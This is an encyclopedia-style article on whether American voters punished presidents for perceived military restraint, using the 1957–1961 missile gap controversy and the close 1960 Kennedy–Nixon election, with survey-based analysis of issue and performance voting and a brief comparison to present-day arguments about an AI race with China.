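# Electoral punishment of perceived weakness in Cold War US presidential campaigns

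## The claim that voters punish restraint

Voters punish restraint when a government loses votes because it built, spent or threatened less than it could have against a foreign rival. Americans associate the idea above all with the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until about 1990. In the usual version of the idea, a challenger accuses the president of weakness, saying that restraint has left the country behind or unsafe, and enough voters agree to turn the president's party out.

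In 1960, John F. Kennedy, a Democratic senator, accused the Republican administration of Dwight Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union open a lead in long-range nuclear missiles, the "missile gap". He narrowly beat Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon. American intelligence established in 1961 that the gap did not exist, but the popular view that the charge helped Kennedy win has lasted. It appears in the title of Karayanis (2026), *Missile Gap, a Myth Kennedy Rode to the White House*.

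In 1980 Ronald Reagan, a former Republican governor of California, accused President Jimmy Carter of answering Soviet expansion with "weakness, inconsistency, vacillation and bluff". Reagan won by 50.8 to 41.0 percent of the popular vote. Mason (2017) recounts in *The Domestic Politics of War and Peace* that Reagan closed the only debate between the two men by asking Americans whether they were better off than four years earlier, and then whether the country was as strong and as respected as it had been. Inflation that year was above 12 percent. The result alone cannot show whether voters who answered no to both questions chose Reagan because of their finances or because of the country's strength and standing.

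The same fear now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. An article in Lawfare quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, each presenting AI as a race that America must not lose to China. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that the case against pacing American development misreads China's capabilities. A president who wanted an AI slowdown, meaning government action that deliberately delays more capable systems, could expect a charge very like Kennedy's.

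### Missiles, deterrence and the Electoral College

Both Cold War governments relied on deterrence, the threat of a devastating reply to an attack. Through most of the 1950s that reply would have come from bombers, which needed hours to arrive. An intercontinental ballistic missile could arrive in about half an hour, and American strategists feared that a country with enough of them might destroy its rival's bombers on the ground and escape retaliation. Missile counts could therefore frighten voters. But a government can build fewer weapons than its rival and still be safe, because deterrence depends on how much of its force would survive an attack. In the 1970s presidents of both parties pursued détente, an easing of tension through talks and arms control. At the time, a hawk was someone who favoured force and pressure against rivals, and a dove was someone who favoured compromise and cooperation.

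Americans elect their president state by state, not by a single national count. Each state has as many electors as it has seats in the two houses of Congress, and almost every state gives all of them to the candidate who comes first there. The candidate with a majority of electors, 270 of 538 today, wins. A few thousand votes in a closely divided state can therefore affect the outcome more than a million in a safe state.

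### A claim in five steps

The claim is really a chain, and it can break anywhere:

1. The government shows restraint.
2. Voters notice, either from events or because an opponent tells them.
3. They dislike the policy, or they infer from it that the leader is weak.
4. Some of them change their vote for that reason.
5. Enough of them do so, in the right states, to matter.

Restraint and accusations of weakness do not always go together. Kennedy's charge rested on a Soviet lead that did not exist, and Carter was increasing defence spending by the time he faced Reagan. An opponent may benefit from a false charge, and a government may show a good deal of restraint without losing votes because nobody makes an issue of it.

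Few voters follow foreign and defense policy closely. In *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, a review of half a century of research, Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues (2006) report that at the height of the Korean War almost a quarter of Americans could not say whether China had a Communist government. In a Cold War survey, only 42 percent knew that the United States belonged to NATO. People with so little information are unlikely to have assessed the missile balance themselves. They learned about restraint mostly from politicians and the press, so any punishment at the polls would have depended in large part on the charge of weakness and who made it.

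Disliking a policy is also different from thinking a leader weak. Leadership strength here means voters' impression that a leader will press the national interest and not back down. The two reactions diverged sharply under Carter. Mason notes that pollsters found support for the individual parts of his foreign policy, including arms talks, but also a widespread belief that America's standing was poor and getting worse.

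Voters who disapprove of a president's restraint may not change their vote. A committed Republican who thought Carter soft on Moscow was going to vote for Reagan anyway. Restraint may also keep the support of doves who would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for a third candidate. The net effect is the votes lost minus the votes kept, and whether it matters depends on the margin. Kennedy led Nixon in the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost anything could have tipped the result. Carter lost by almost ten points, so he would still have lost for other reasons even if perceived weakness had lost him several times Kennedy's margin.

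In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) tested a general version of the claim by studying leaders in international rivalries between 1950 and 1990. He used event history analysis, which estimates what makes an event, in this case a leader's removal, more or less likely over time. He found strong evidence that leaders who offered a rival cooperation and got none back suffered electorally compared with leaders who took a harder line. This is serious support for the fear of punishment, but the study connects leaders' conduct to electoral outcomes without observing the voters themselves. The finding also doesn't cover leaders whose rivals matched their restraint.

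### Issue voting and performance voting

Political scientists distinguish two ways foreign policy could affect how people vote. In issue voting, people choose the candidate whose policy positions are closest to their own. In performance voting, they reward or punish the party in power for how things have gone, whatever its policies were.

The usual model of issue voting places voters and candidates on a line, such as a seven-point scale for defence spending on which 1 is a large cut and 7 a large increase. A voter at *v* prefers the candidate whose position *c* gives the smaller distance |*v* − *c*|. If a restrained president is at 3 and a hawkish challenger at 7, a voter at 6 defects to the challenger, who is one point away instead of three, while a voter at 4 stays with the president for the same reason. The model does not favour hawks as such. Restraint loses votes only if more of the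 persuadable voters are nearer to the challenger, and a challenger can take a position too hawkish for most of them.

Aldrich and colleagues set out three conditions for issue voting on foreign policy. Voters must hold a coherent attitude, they must be able to recall it when choosing a candidate, and the candidates must differ enough for voters to prefer one of them on that basis.

Early scholars doubted that voters held attitudes on foreign policy at all. The political scientist Gabriel Almond compared public opinion on foreign affairs to mood swings. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro later collected 425 foreign policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and 1982, and found that on about half of them opinion had moved by no more than six percentage points. The public as a whole was therefore fairly steady, but this doesn't show that each voter had a settled view,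 since individual changes can cancel out in a total.

Whether an attitude comes to mind depends on the issue's salience, the weight voters give it when they choose. Politicians and journalists have considerable influence over salience. The review's best illustration is the Iraq war in the 2004 election. About a third of voters called foreign policy the most important factor in their choice, and among them opinions about the war mattered more than opinions about which candidate would handle the economy better. Among everyone else, judgments of the war had little effect. A charge of weakness may work in the same way, by making defence more salient without changing anyone's opinion of it.

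Issue voting requires voters to see a difference between the candidates. According to Aldrich and colleagues, voters rarely had a chance to tell presidential candidates apart on foreign policy between 1948 and 1972, because both parties accepted the containment of Soviet power. In 1960, Kennedy and Nixon argued over who would back Taiwan more firmly, so a voter who wanted a tougher line had no obvious dove to reject. By 1980 the parties had separated, and surveys from 1980 and 1984 showed that people saw wider differences between the candidates on foreign and defence issues than on domestic ones. If issue voting punished restraint in this period, it is much more likely to have done so in 1980 than in 1960.

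Performance voting requires far less of people, who need only a sense of whether things are going well, not a view on missile numbers. According to the review, foreign affairs suit this kind of voting because the outcomes are important and easy to judge, while the policies behind them are complicated and even experts are unsure how the two connect. *Iraq the vote* (Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver, 2007) also examined the 2004 election, in which the sitting president had used force. It found that people's judgments of whether the war had been right and whether it would succeed both helped determine how they voted.

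The difference between issue voting and performance voting matters to a government weighing restraint. Under issue voting, it loses votes as soon as voters learn of a policy they dislike. Under performance voting, it loses votes only if something visibly goes wrong, and a hawkish government would lose votes for the same failure. In a middle case, voters see a failure and accept the opponent's claim that softness caused it, as Reagan invited them to do.

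### Telling punishment apart from other causes

Restraint, a bad economy, a visible failure abroad and a poor candidate can all be present in one defeat, but each should produce a different voting pattern. If voters punished restraint, the president should have lost more support among people who already wanted a tougher policy than among others of the same party who judged the economy the same way. If they were reacting to the economy, doves whose incomes had fallen should have defected about as readily as hawks. If they were simply reacting to failure, the long captivity of American hostages in Iran, which began exactly a year before the 1980 election, should have hurt Carter with hawks and doves alike. If they doubted the candidate, ratings of his competence should predict defections better than opinions on defence do.

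A voter's impression that the president was weak is the hardest thing to trace to a particular cause. It may have come from arms talks with Moscow, the hostage crisis in Iran, or prices he seemed unable to control.

Some analysts forecast the vote from economic figures and attribute any difference between the forecast and the result to foreign policy. That difference depends on the forecasting model. Aldrich and colleagues describe two analyses of the 2004 election that used different models. One found that George W. Bush did worse than the economy predicted and attributed the shortfall to Iraq, while the other found no substantial harm from the war. It is therefore better to study individual voters.

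### What the surveys measure

Most of what scholars know about individual voters in these elections comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), academic surveys conducted at every presidential election since 1948. Interviewers question a sample of citizens before the election, and most of them again afterwards, about party loyalty, the candidates, the issues and their vote. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, which long ran the surveys, describes the theory that grew out of them as a "funnel of causality," in which social background and party attachment come first, and opinions on issues and candidates act later and closer to the vote.

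The ANES survey improved a great deal between the 1960 and 1980 elections. ANES's *1960 Time Series Study* covers 1,181 people, most of whom had also taken part in 1956 or 1958. A sample that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, many times Kennedy's lead, so no analysis of it can establish whether a small effect decided the election. The study also predates the seven-point scales, which were introduced in 1968. ANES's *1980 Time Series Study*, with 1,614 interviews before the election and 1,408 after it, added scales on defence spending and on policy towards Russia. It also introduced a standard set of questions about leaders' traits and the feelings they aroused. The 1960 study has no equivalent set, so researchers must infer how strong Kennedy and Nixon seemed to voters from less direct answers.

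### Why a correlation is not enough

Even if a survey shows that people who wanted more defence spending voted heavily for Reagan, Carter's restraint may not have driven them away. They could have chosen Reagan because of inflation and then adopted his views on defence.

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz makes the fullest case, in *Follow the Leader* (2012), that citizens often pick a politician first and adopt that politician's policies afterwards. He gave an example from one poll in a piece for YouGov during the 2012 campaign. Among people who knew where the parties stood on abortion, 74 percent of those who wanted it always legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, against 14 percent of those who wanted it never legal. Because abortion has nothing to do with Afghanistan, Lenz concluded that people were adjusting at least one opinion to fit their candidate.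 That is probably right for many of them, though a general liberal or conservative outlook could also produce some of the gap.

Voters can also misjudge where candidates stand. Page and Richard Brody found in 1968 that many people attributed their own position on Vietnam to whichever candidate they already liked, which researchers call projection. Bartels (2002) showed in *Beyond the Running Tally* that party loyalty affects even how Democrats and Republicans perceive objective political events. Performance voting is therefore also vulnerable to bias, since a voter who has come to dislike the president may start to see more failures.

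These findings weaken the best evidence for issue voting in 1980. In research that the 2006 review summarises, Aldrich and two co-authors found that large majorities could place the candidates correctly on foreign policy in 1980 and 1984, and that views on foreign policy affected the vote at least as much as domestic issues did. Lenz used a harder test, which counted only people who identified the parties' positions correctly in two separate interviews. Their share never passed half, according to a university press release, *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012). The two results conflict less than they appear to, because someone guessing which of two parties is more hawkish will be right half the time in one interview but only a quarter of the time in both.

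Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, can help show whether voters' opinions shape their choice of candidate or follow it. ANES's *1980 Major Panel Study* began with 1,008 people in January and February 1980 and still had 764 of them after the November election. If, among people who supported Carter in the winter, those who already wanted more defence spending were more likely to abandon him by the autumn, that would indicate issue voting. If people became more hawkish after moving to Reagan, their opinions were following their vote. Lenz found much more of the second pattern than the first in the elections he could study this way.

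Panel surveys can miss voters who change their minds before the first interview. Lenz partly concedes this when he says that the voters who care deeply about policy seem to decide before campaigns begin. Someone who gave up on Carter over arms control in 1979, for example, would have done so before the first interview. Damage to a party's reputation develops even more slowly. Aldrich and colleagues trace a lasting Republican advantage on foreign policy to 1972, when the Democratic candidate, George McGovern, promised to bring the troops home from Vietnam within six months and the public came to see his party as soft on defence. In a study confined to one election year, that kind of punishment would look like ordinary party loyalty. Scholars still dispute whether policy views mostly shape voters' choice of candidate or the reverse, and *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader* (2019) revisits Lenz's work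 in light of criticism.

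## The missile gap charge, 1957 to 1961

### What Eisenhower held back

Eisenhower kept a ceiling on defence spending through the late 1950s and refused to rush the first long-range missiles into mass production. He expected the rivalry with Moscow to last for decades and worried that sustained heavy arms spending would damage the economy. Nuclear weapons helped him economise. Under his declared policy of massive retaliation, the United States would answer a major Soviet attack with a nuclear strike, so it did not have to match the Soviet army in size.

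Eisenhower also had a technical reason to wait. The Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), burned liquid fuel, took time to prepare for launch and was vulnerable on the ground. Two better missiles were only a few years away. Submarines would carry the Polaris underwater, and the Air Force would scatter the Minuteman among hardened shelters. Hundreds of extra Atlases would soon have been obsolete. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of studies and declassified documents, the government planned in late 1957 to have just 24 Atlases ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. After 1957 Eisenhower's administration responded to Soviet advances by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, but he did much less than his critics wanted and less than the country could have afforded.

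### Where the forecasts came from

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans could infer that such a rocket might also carry a nuclear warhead. A month later a panel of outside experts delivered the Gaither Report. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and the protection of civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The panel went much further and warned that a year of maximum danger was approaching, in which a surprise missile attack could leave the United States unable to retaliate in strength. The report was secret, but the press soon learned its main points, and one headline read "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

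The same month, the CIA and the other US intelligence services jointly issued the first alarming official forecast, a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it ran a crash programme.

Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about aircraft. In 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, added guesses about factory space and working shifts, and helped to produce a forecast of 500 bombers within a few years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19. This suggested that the factory was building in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The forecast collapsed just as Sputnik was launched. In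 Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence in effect reused the number for ICBMs. The CIA's sceptics accepted this because they too believed that Moscow wanted a force big enough to strike first.

The best evidence against the new forecast was how seldom the Soviets tested. By the summer of 1958 they had fired only six ICBMs. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland, an aircraft executive, expected 20 to 30 further tests between November 1958 and the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15 and concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, forwarded the panel's report to the president to help him prepare for talks with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev (Dulles, in *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*).

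In February 1960 the agencies approved the next estimate, which reflected the slower pace and counted missiles on launchers, the ones Moscow could fire. An internal CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection compares the estimate's forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Joint estimate | Air Force dissent | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
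| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The Arms Control Association gives an even lower count, two deployed Soviet missiles at the end of 1960, and by either count the United States was never behind.

The Air Force's figure for mid-1961, the date that mattered most in the argument, fell within everyone else's range, though popular accounts often blame the Air Force for the error. It did have an interest in a large Soviet threat that would justify large American forces. But the joint estimate for that date was itself 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had watched the Soviets keep testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and reasonably inferred that they meant to deploy it widely. They did not know that Moscow had decided against this because the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile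 for long. The Soviets built very few launchers and put their effort into the missile's successors. Khrushchev had made much the same choice as Eisenhower, but he hid it by boasting.

### From secret forecasts to a public charge

Khrushchev declared in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and he liked to say that its factories turned them out like sausages. When his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles hardly mattered as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

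In the United States, the charge of weakness began with leaks from the Air Force. In the summer of 1958, some of its officers complained that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. The story reached Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who now worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. Lanphier took it to his former boss Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been secretary of the Air Force and hoped to run for president in 1960. The two men confronted CIA director Allen Dulles that August. Dulles ordered an inquiry, which found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier's sources had most likely been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

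Lanphier replied that six tests were far too few for a country about to field hundreds of missiles, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. He was right, but the small number of tests should have led him to doubt the forecast, as it led the CIA to do over the following months. Symington instead wrote to Eisenhower on 29 August that the intelligence agencies were misleading him.

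Other leaks went to the press. Timothy Naftali said at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's historians' panel, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that the columnist Joseph Alsop and others built their case on leaked Air Force estimates, which made the wildest assumptions. Most Democratic senators had seen no other estimates. When officials denied that there would be a gap, these senators concluded that the officials were fools or liars.

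The administration made the dispute worse in January 1960 by changing how it estimated Soviet missile numbers. A year earlier, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had told senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, now announced that there was no gap, explaining that the new estimate described what the Soviets would probably build, while the old ones had described what they could build. The change was sensible, but it came at the start of an election year and removed a political embarrassment. Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing a Senate inquiry and hoped to be president, said he wanted to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles defended the estimate at a bitter closed hearing on 29 January but persuaded few of the senators.

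Kennedy had used the issue in his 1958 campaign for re-election to the Senate. He blamed the country's position in the missile race on complacency, rivalry among the armed services and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". He was more careful in a Senate speech in February 1960, saying he wanted to avoid disputes over dates and numbers. He argued that in an age of uncertainty the country should "err on the side of security", which did not depend on any particular forecast. By October, as the Democratic nominee, he had dropped this caution and told a television audience that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

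The charge was mostly a prediction, then, and nobody could disprove it by counting the missiles that existed in 1960.

### Why the administration could not refute it

Since 1956 American pilots had been photographing the Soviet Union from the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet. Nobody in Congress knew about the flights. When Symington complained in 1958, Eisenhower could tell him only that Symington's Air Force sources did not see all the intelligence that reached the top of the government. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* gives the usual explanation for Nixon's silence during the campaign, which is that the photographs proved the Soviet force was small and he was protecting the secret.

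Secrecy limited how the administration could answer the charge, but the aerial photographs were also not conclusive. The planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower had halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for arms control. In the spring of 1960 an official working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the known test range, and classed four others as possible. It thought most of the rest doubtful or ruled them out, and could not decide about twelve. Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's leading missile analysts, estimated that a programme on the forecast scale would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them. This was strong circumstantial evidence against such a programme, but Air Force generals could still reply that the missiles were in areas the planes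 had not photographed.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, one of the four possible ICBM sites. The plane's existence was now public, so the administration no longer had to keep it secret. But the flights over the Soviet Union stopped, and the administration went into the campaign with no new photographs of the disputed sites. The first successful spy satellite, Corona, returned its film in August and covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 missions together. Corona did not photograph an ICBM site until December, after the election.

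Publishing the official forecast would not have helped Eisenhower, because it projected at least 140 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, against 65 American Atlas missiles in the 1957 plan. Eisenhower was confident despite the forecast because he had asked his staff secretary to find out what had become of the bomber gap, learned how the analysts had arrived at it, and saw no reason to trust the same methods again. He turned out to be right, but in 1960 he was asking the public to take his word over that of his own intelligence services.

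### What Dulles told Kennedy

On 23 July 1960, ten days after winning the Democratic nomination, Kennedy received a secret briefing of a little over two hours from Dulles, the CIA director. In 1952 the agency had sent junior officers to the candidates with written summaries. This time the director went himself and discussed sensitive matters at length, according to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*. A memo of 20 July, CIA (1960), listed Kennedy's public themes, including his claims that the balance of power was shifting towards the Communists and that America needed greater military strength.

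Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses Dulles's letter to Eisenhower about the briefing to challenge the legend that Kennedy learned the truth about the missile gap only as president. The letter shows that Dulles covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers, as well as Berlin, Cuba, the Congo and much else. Kennedy then asked how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles said that this was a question for the Defense Department, and Kennedy replied that he hoped to see Secretary Gates. Dulles therefore told Kennedy about Soviet missiles but did not compare them with American ones, and that comparison mattered most to the missile gap charge.

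Historians disagree about how much Kennedy understood. Day argues that after July he could not claim to be unaware of the intelligence, but grants that he could still legitimately side with the Air Force while the evidence was incomplete. Daniel Horner concluded, in a study quoted by the Arms Control Association, that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what the administration's officials told him. Kaplan said at the Kennedy Library that the candidates knew nothing about these secrets and, in a way, did not want to.

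The letter does not record any numbers, but the estimates of the time indicate what an honest briefer could have said. February's estimate was still in force on 23 July. The agencies disagreed so much over its replacement, dated 1 August, that they printed three forecasts for mid-1963: 400 missiles from the CIA, 700 from the Air Force and 200 from the Army and Navy. Most of them agreed that the Soviets had about ten then. An honest briefer would therefore have told Kennedy that the Soviets had very few missiles but would probably have hundreds within three years, and that the experts disagreed about how many. He had good reason to know that his charge was in dispute, but there is no good evidence that he knew it was false, because his briefers did not know that either. A later CIA memo describes another session with Kennedy during the campaign, which dealt only with a visit by Khrushchev,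 so he may not have heard any more about missiles before the vote.

### Why Kennedy ran on defence

Kennedy also promised to raise defence spending, which became his main difference with Nixon on foreign policy. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Friedman examines the campaign's papers to find out why Kennedy made this promise. He argues more broadly that candidates take hawkish positions to look strong, and he also tests this argument with surveys and an experiment.

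The papers show that Kennedy's advisers worried about his standing on foreign affairs. Nixon had been vice president for eight years and had argued with Khrushchev on camera. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who advised Kennedy on public opinion, wrote in August 1960 that foreign affairs was the first question on voters' minds and also "Kennedy's area of greatest weakness". George Belknap, another opinion analyst, had reported in June that people wanted peace but cared little about particular foreign issues. They tended to use debates on those issues to judge the candidates themselves, and Belknap feared that Nixon would make toughness the difference between the two men.

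Pool wrote that Kennedy's positions "will not directly affect many votes", and that the purpose of discussing specific issues was to improve Kennedy's image by showing what he knew. This is good evidence that Kennedy's advisers were thinking about his image, but weaker evidence that they were thinking about making him look strong, since the qualities Pool named were knowledge and competence.

Other advisers made the link to strength. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had proposed a defence build-up as early as May 1959, as the foreign-policy side of a promise to "get America moving again". Walt Rostow, Kennedy's chief adviser on national security, thought the position let the candidate appear ready to "seize the initiative" abroad. After the third television debate, the pollster Louis Harris noted with satisfaction that defence kept Kennedy on the attack. He wrote that Nixon could only answer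 that all was well and that America had not really lost anything. Kennedy himself accused the administration of putting "a balanced budget ahead of a balance of power" and said the country needed a commander-in-chief, not a bookkeeper.

Nixon could have deprived Kennedy of the issue by promising to spend as much on defence, and Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, was pressing him to do something similar. But Nixon was running on the record of Eisenhower, who had held military budgets down for years. In the summer of 1960 Rostow saw an opportunity for Kennedy, writing that Nixon was "already torn" between carrying on Eisenhower's policies and presenting himself as a young man of independence and vigour. Matching Kennedy's spending would mean admitting that the administration Nixon had served in had left the country exposed, but refusing would make him look complacent.

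Schlesinger had warned from the start that the plan would fail against Rockefeller, who had no such record to defend. In 1965, Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy agreed and thought Rockefeller might have beaten him. Sorensen's account deserves less weight than the memos because he published it after the victory. But the memos also suggest that the charge of weakness worked as well as it did partly because Nixon could not disown the policy.

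### What the public wanted

In a 1960 Gallup poll, only 22 percent of Americans said that the country was spending too little on defence. Respondents could also say that spending was too high or about right, and someone who thinks a budget about right may not much mind an increase. The poll therefore does not establish Friedman's conclusion that Kennedy campaigned on a position "that voters overwhelmingly opposed".

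The best guide to the other answers is *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980), which compares polls on the question over four decades. The share of Americans who wanted to spend less held steady at about 20 percent in the 1950s. Around 1960, more people said "too little" than "too much". If that was also true of the poll Friedman cites, fewer than 22 percent wanted cuts, and well over half of the public was either content with the budget or had no opinion. Kennedy's promise would then have had few committed supporters or opponents, making it a smaller risk than Friedman suggests. The poll does support Friedman's basic point that Kennedy was not responding to popular demand for a build-up.

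Many Americans believed the charge, but few wanted to spend more on defence. Burkee (2004) cites a finding that 47 percent of Americans thought in 1960 that the Soviets were ahead in missiles and rockets.

### The gap disappears and the build-up goes ahead

Kennedy took office in January 1961 after a victory so narrow that its causes are still in dispute. Within three weeks his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap.

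The intelligence agencies took longer to agree. In the spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. But he was only one source and might have been mistaken or lying, and the June estimate still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers. Over the summer better satellite photographs showed that many suspected sites were not missile bases or were still in early construction. On 21 September a new estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, still above the true number of four, and forecast no marked increase in the coming months. Alsop, who had done much to spread the alarm, published the gist of the new estimate four days later. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

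American missile production did not slow to match. The administration had already asked Congress for more money twice in 1961, and together the requests raised the defence budget by more than 15 percent, according to the publisher's summary of Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004). The administration then settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Kaplan told the Kennedy Library audience how McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted 2,000, and the White House thought 600 would be enough. When Kennedy asked about his choice, McNamara said it was the lowest number he could get the Chiefs to accept. He was imposing new methods of analysis on the generals at the time and had other disputes with them to win.

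Naftali described a second political reason for the missile buildup. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had so few. The answer was that Moscow might start a large programme at any time, and the United States could be behind in four years, the length of a presidential term. Kennedy had won office by accusing his predecessors of letting a gap open. He would have been an easy target for the same accusation if he had cut the American programme and the Soviets had then expanded theirs.

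Preble goes further, arguing that the administration deliberately kept the myth alive to justify a build-up it wanted anyway. His argument fits Kennedy's campaign promises, which also included larger conventional forces that had little to do with Soviet missile numbers. It fits less well with McNamara's early briefing and Gilpatric's speech, both of which undercut the myth in public. Kennedy joked in private about his part in the myth, including himself among its creators when McNamara complained, in a conversation Kennedy was secretly recording, that patriotic but misguided people had created it.

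## What decided the 1960 election

### A few thousand votes

On 8 November 1960 Kennedy won 34,220,984 votes to Nixon's 34,108,157, a margin of 112,827 votes, or about 0.17 percentage points. They would have tied in the popular vote if about one voter in 1,200 had switched from Kennedy to Nixon. Even this count is open to argument, because Alabamians voted for electors individually and some of the Democratic electors had not promised to support Kennedy. Historians therefore have to decide how many of the party's votes there to credit to him.

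Kennedy's lead in the Electoral College was wider, 303 to 219, with 269 needed to win. Another 15 electors voted for Harry Byrd, a conservative Democratic senator who was not running. But several of the states Kennedy won were extremely close. Each vote switched from the leader to his rival cuts the margin by two, so a state changes hands if the number of switched votes is just over half the winning margin.

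| State | Electors | Kennedy's lead | Switches needed for Nixon to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 3 | 115 | 58 |
| New Mexico | 4 | 2,294 | 1,148 |
| Illinois | 27 | 8,858 | 4,430 |
| Missouri | 13 | 9,980 | 4,991 |
| Minnesota | 11 | 22,018 | 11,010 |
| Texas | 24 | 46,257 | 23,129 |

If 9,421 voters in Illinois and Missouri had switched from Kennedy to Nixon, Kennedy would have had 263 electors and Nixon 259, and the House of Representatives would have had to choose the president. If another 11,010 had switched in Minnesota, Nixon would have had 270 electors and won the presidency. Together, these 20,431 people were about three in every 10,000 who voted nationwide.

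Almost any event in the campaign could have changed that many votes. In October Kennedy telephoned Coretta Scott King while her husband, the civil rights leader Martin Luther King, was in jail in Georgia. King's father then endorsed Kennedy, which may have brought him enough black votes in Chicago to carry Illinois. Lyndon Johnson's place on the ticket may have saved Texas. Nixon had promised to visit all fifty states and spent part of the last weekend in Alaska, which had three electoral votes, while Kennedy campaigned in New Jersey, Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Each of these could have been decisive, meaning that Kennedy would have lost without it, and they could all have been decisive at once.

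*Stability and Change in 1960* (Converse, Campbell and colleagues, 1961), the main academic study of the election, begins with the point that people can plausibly call any event "critical" if it might have moved a small number of votes. The study therefore examines why the country divided almost evenly, when it might have split 60 to 40 either way, and leaves aside the last few thousand votes. The missile gap charge could certainly have moved 10,000 votes, but surveys are more useful for judging whether it moved millions.

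### How a typical Democrat would have done

Converse and his colleagues at the University of Michigan interviewed a national sample before and after the 1956 election. In the autumn of 1960 they questioned more than 1,100 of the same people again and added new respondents to bring the sample up to date. Most of the returning respondents had reported their 1956 vote at the time, so the researchers had the unusual advantage of not relying on later recollections. Many people misremembered that vote when asked again in 1958 and 1960.

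The study compares Kennedy's result with a "normal vote", the result to expect when the candidates and events of the year favour neither party. The Michigan surveys sort people into seven groups, from strong Democrats through independents to strong Republicans. Turnout and loyalty in each group rise and fall in a regular way as conditions favour one party or the other. Having observed good years for both parties, the researchers could estimate what each group would do in a balanced year. If group *k* makes up a share *p* of the public, a share *t* of it normally votes, and a share *d* of those voters normally choose the Democrat, then

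expected Democratic share = Σ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ*d*ₖ / Σ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ

In 1960 a typical Democrat could have expected about 53 or 54 percent of the vote for the two main parties. Kennedy got 50.1 percent, three or four points less.

Other polls also showed the Republicans as the minority party. In a Gallup survey of 9,415 voters reported in TIME's *Anatomy of the Electorate*, 47 percent called themselves Democrats, 30 percent Republicans and 23 percent independents. A Republican could win only by taking most of the independents.

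Eisenhower had done better than that in 1952 and 1956. More than a quarter of Democrats voted for him, according to *Religion and Politics* (Converse 1961), which is based on the same survey. But they still thought of themselves as Democrats and mostly voted for the party's other candidates. In 1960 the Constitution barred Eisenhower from a third term, and many of them returned to voting for the Democratic candidate. Among people who voted in both 1956 and 1960, 17 percent moved from Eisenhower to Kennedy and only 6 percent from Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in 1956, to Nixon. The absence of a very popular candidate can explain much of this large swing against the Republicans, without any failure by the administration.

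The missile gap might still have hurt the Republicans by turning people into Democrats between 1957 and 1960. The normal vote would not show this, because it takes party loyalties as given. But Converse and colleagues found much the same division of loyalties in 1959 and 1960 as earlier in the decade, and few individuals in their panel had changed sides. Gallup's figures are a little less clear, since they show the Republicans losing more supporters than the Democrats after 1956 as the number of independents grew. Neither source suggests that the alarm after Sputnik converted a large part of the public.

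### Kennedy's religion

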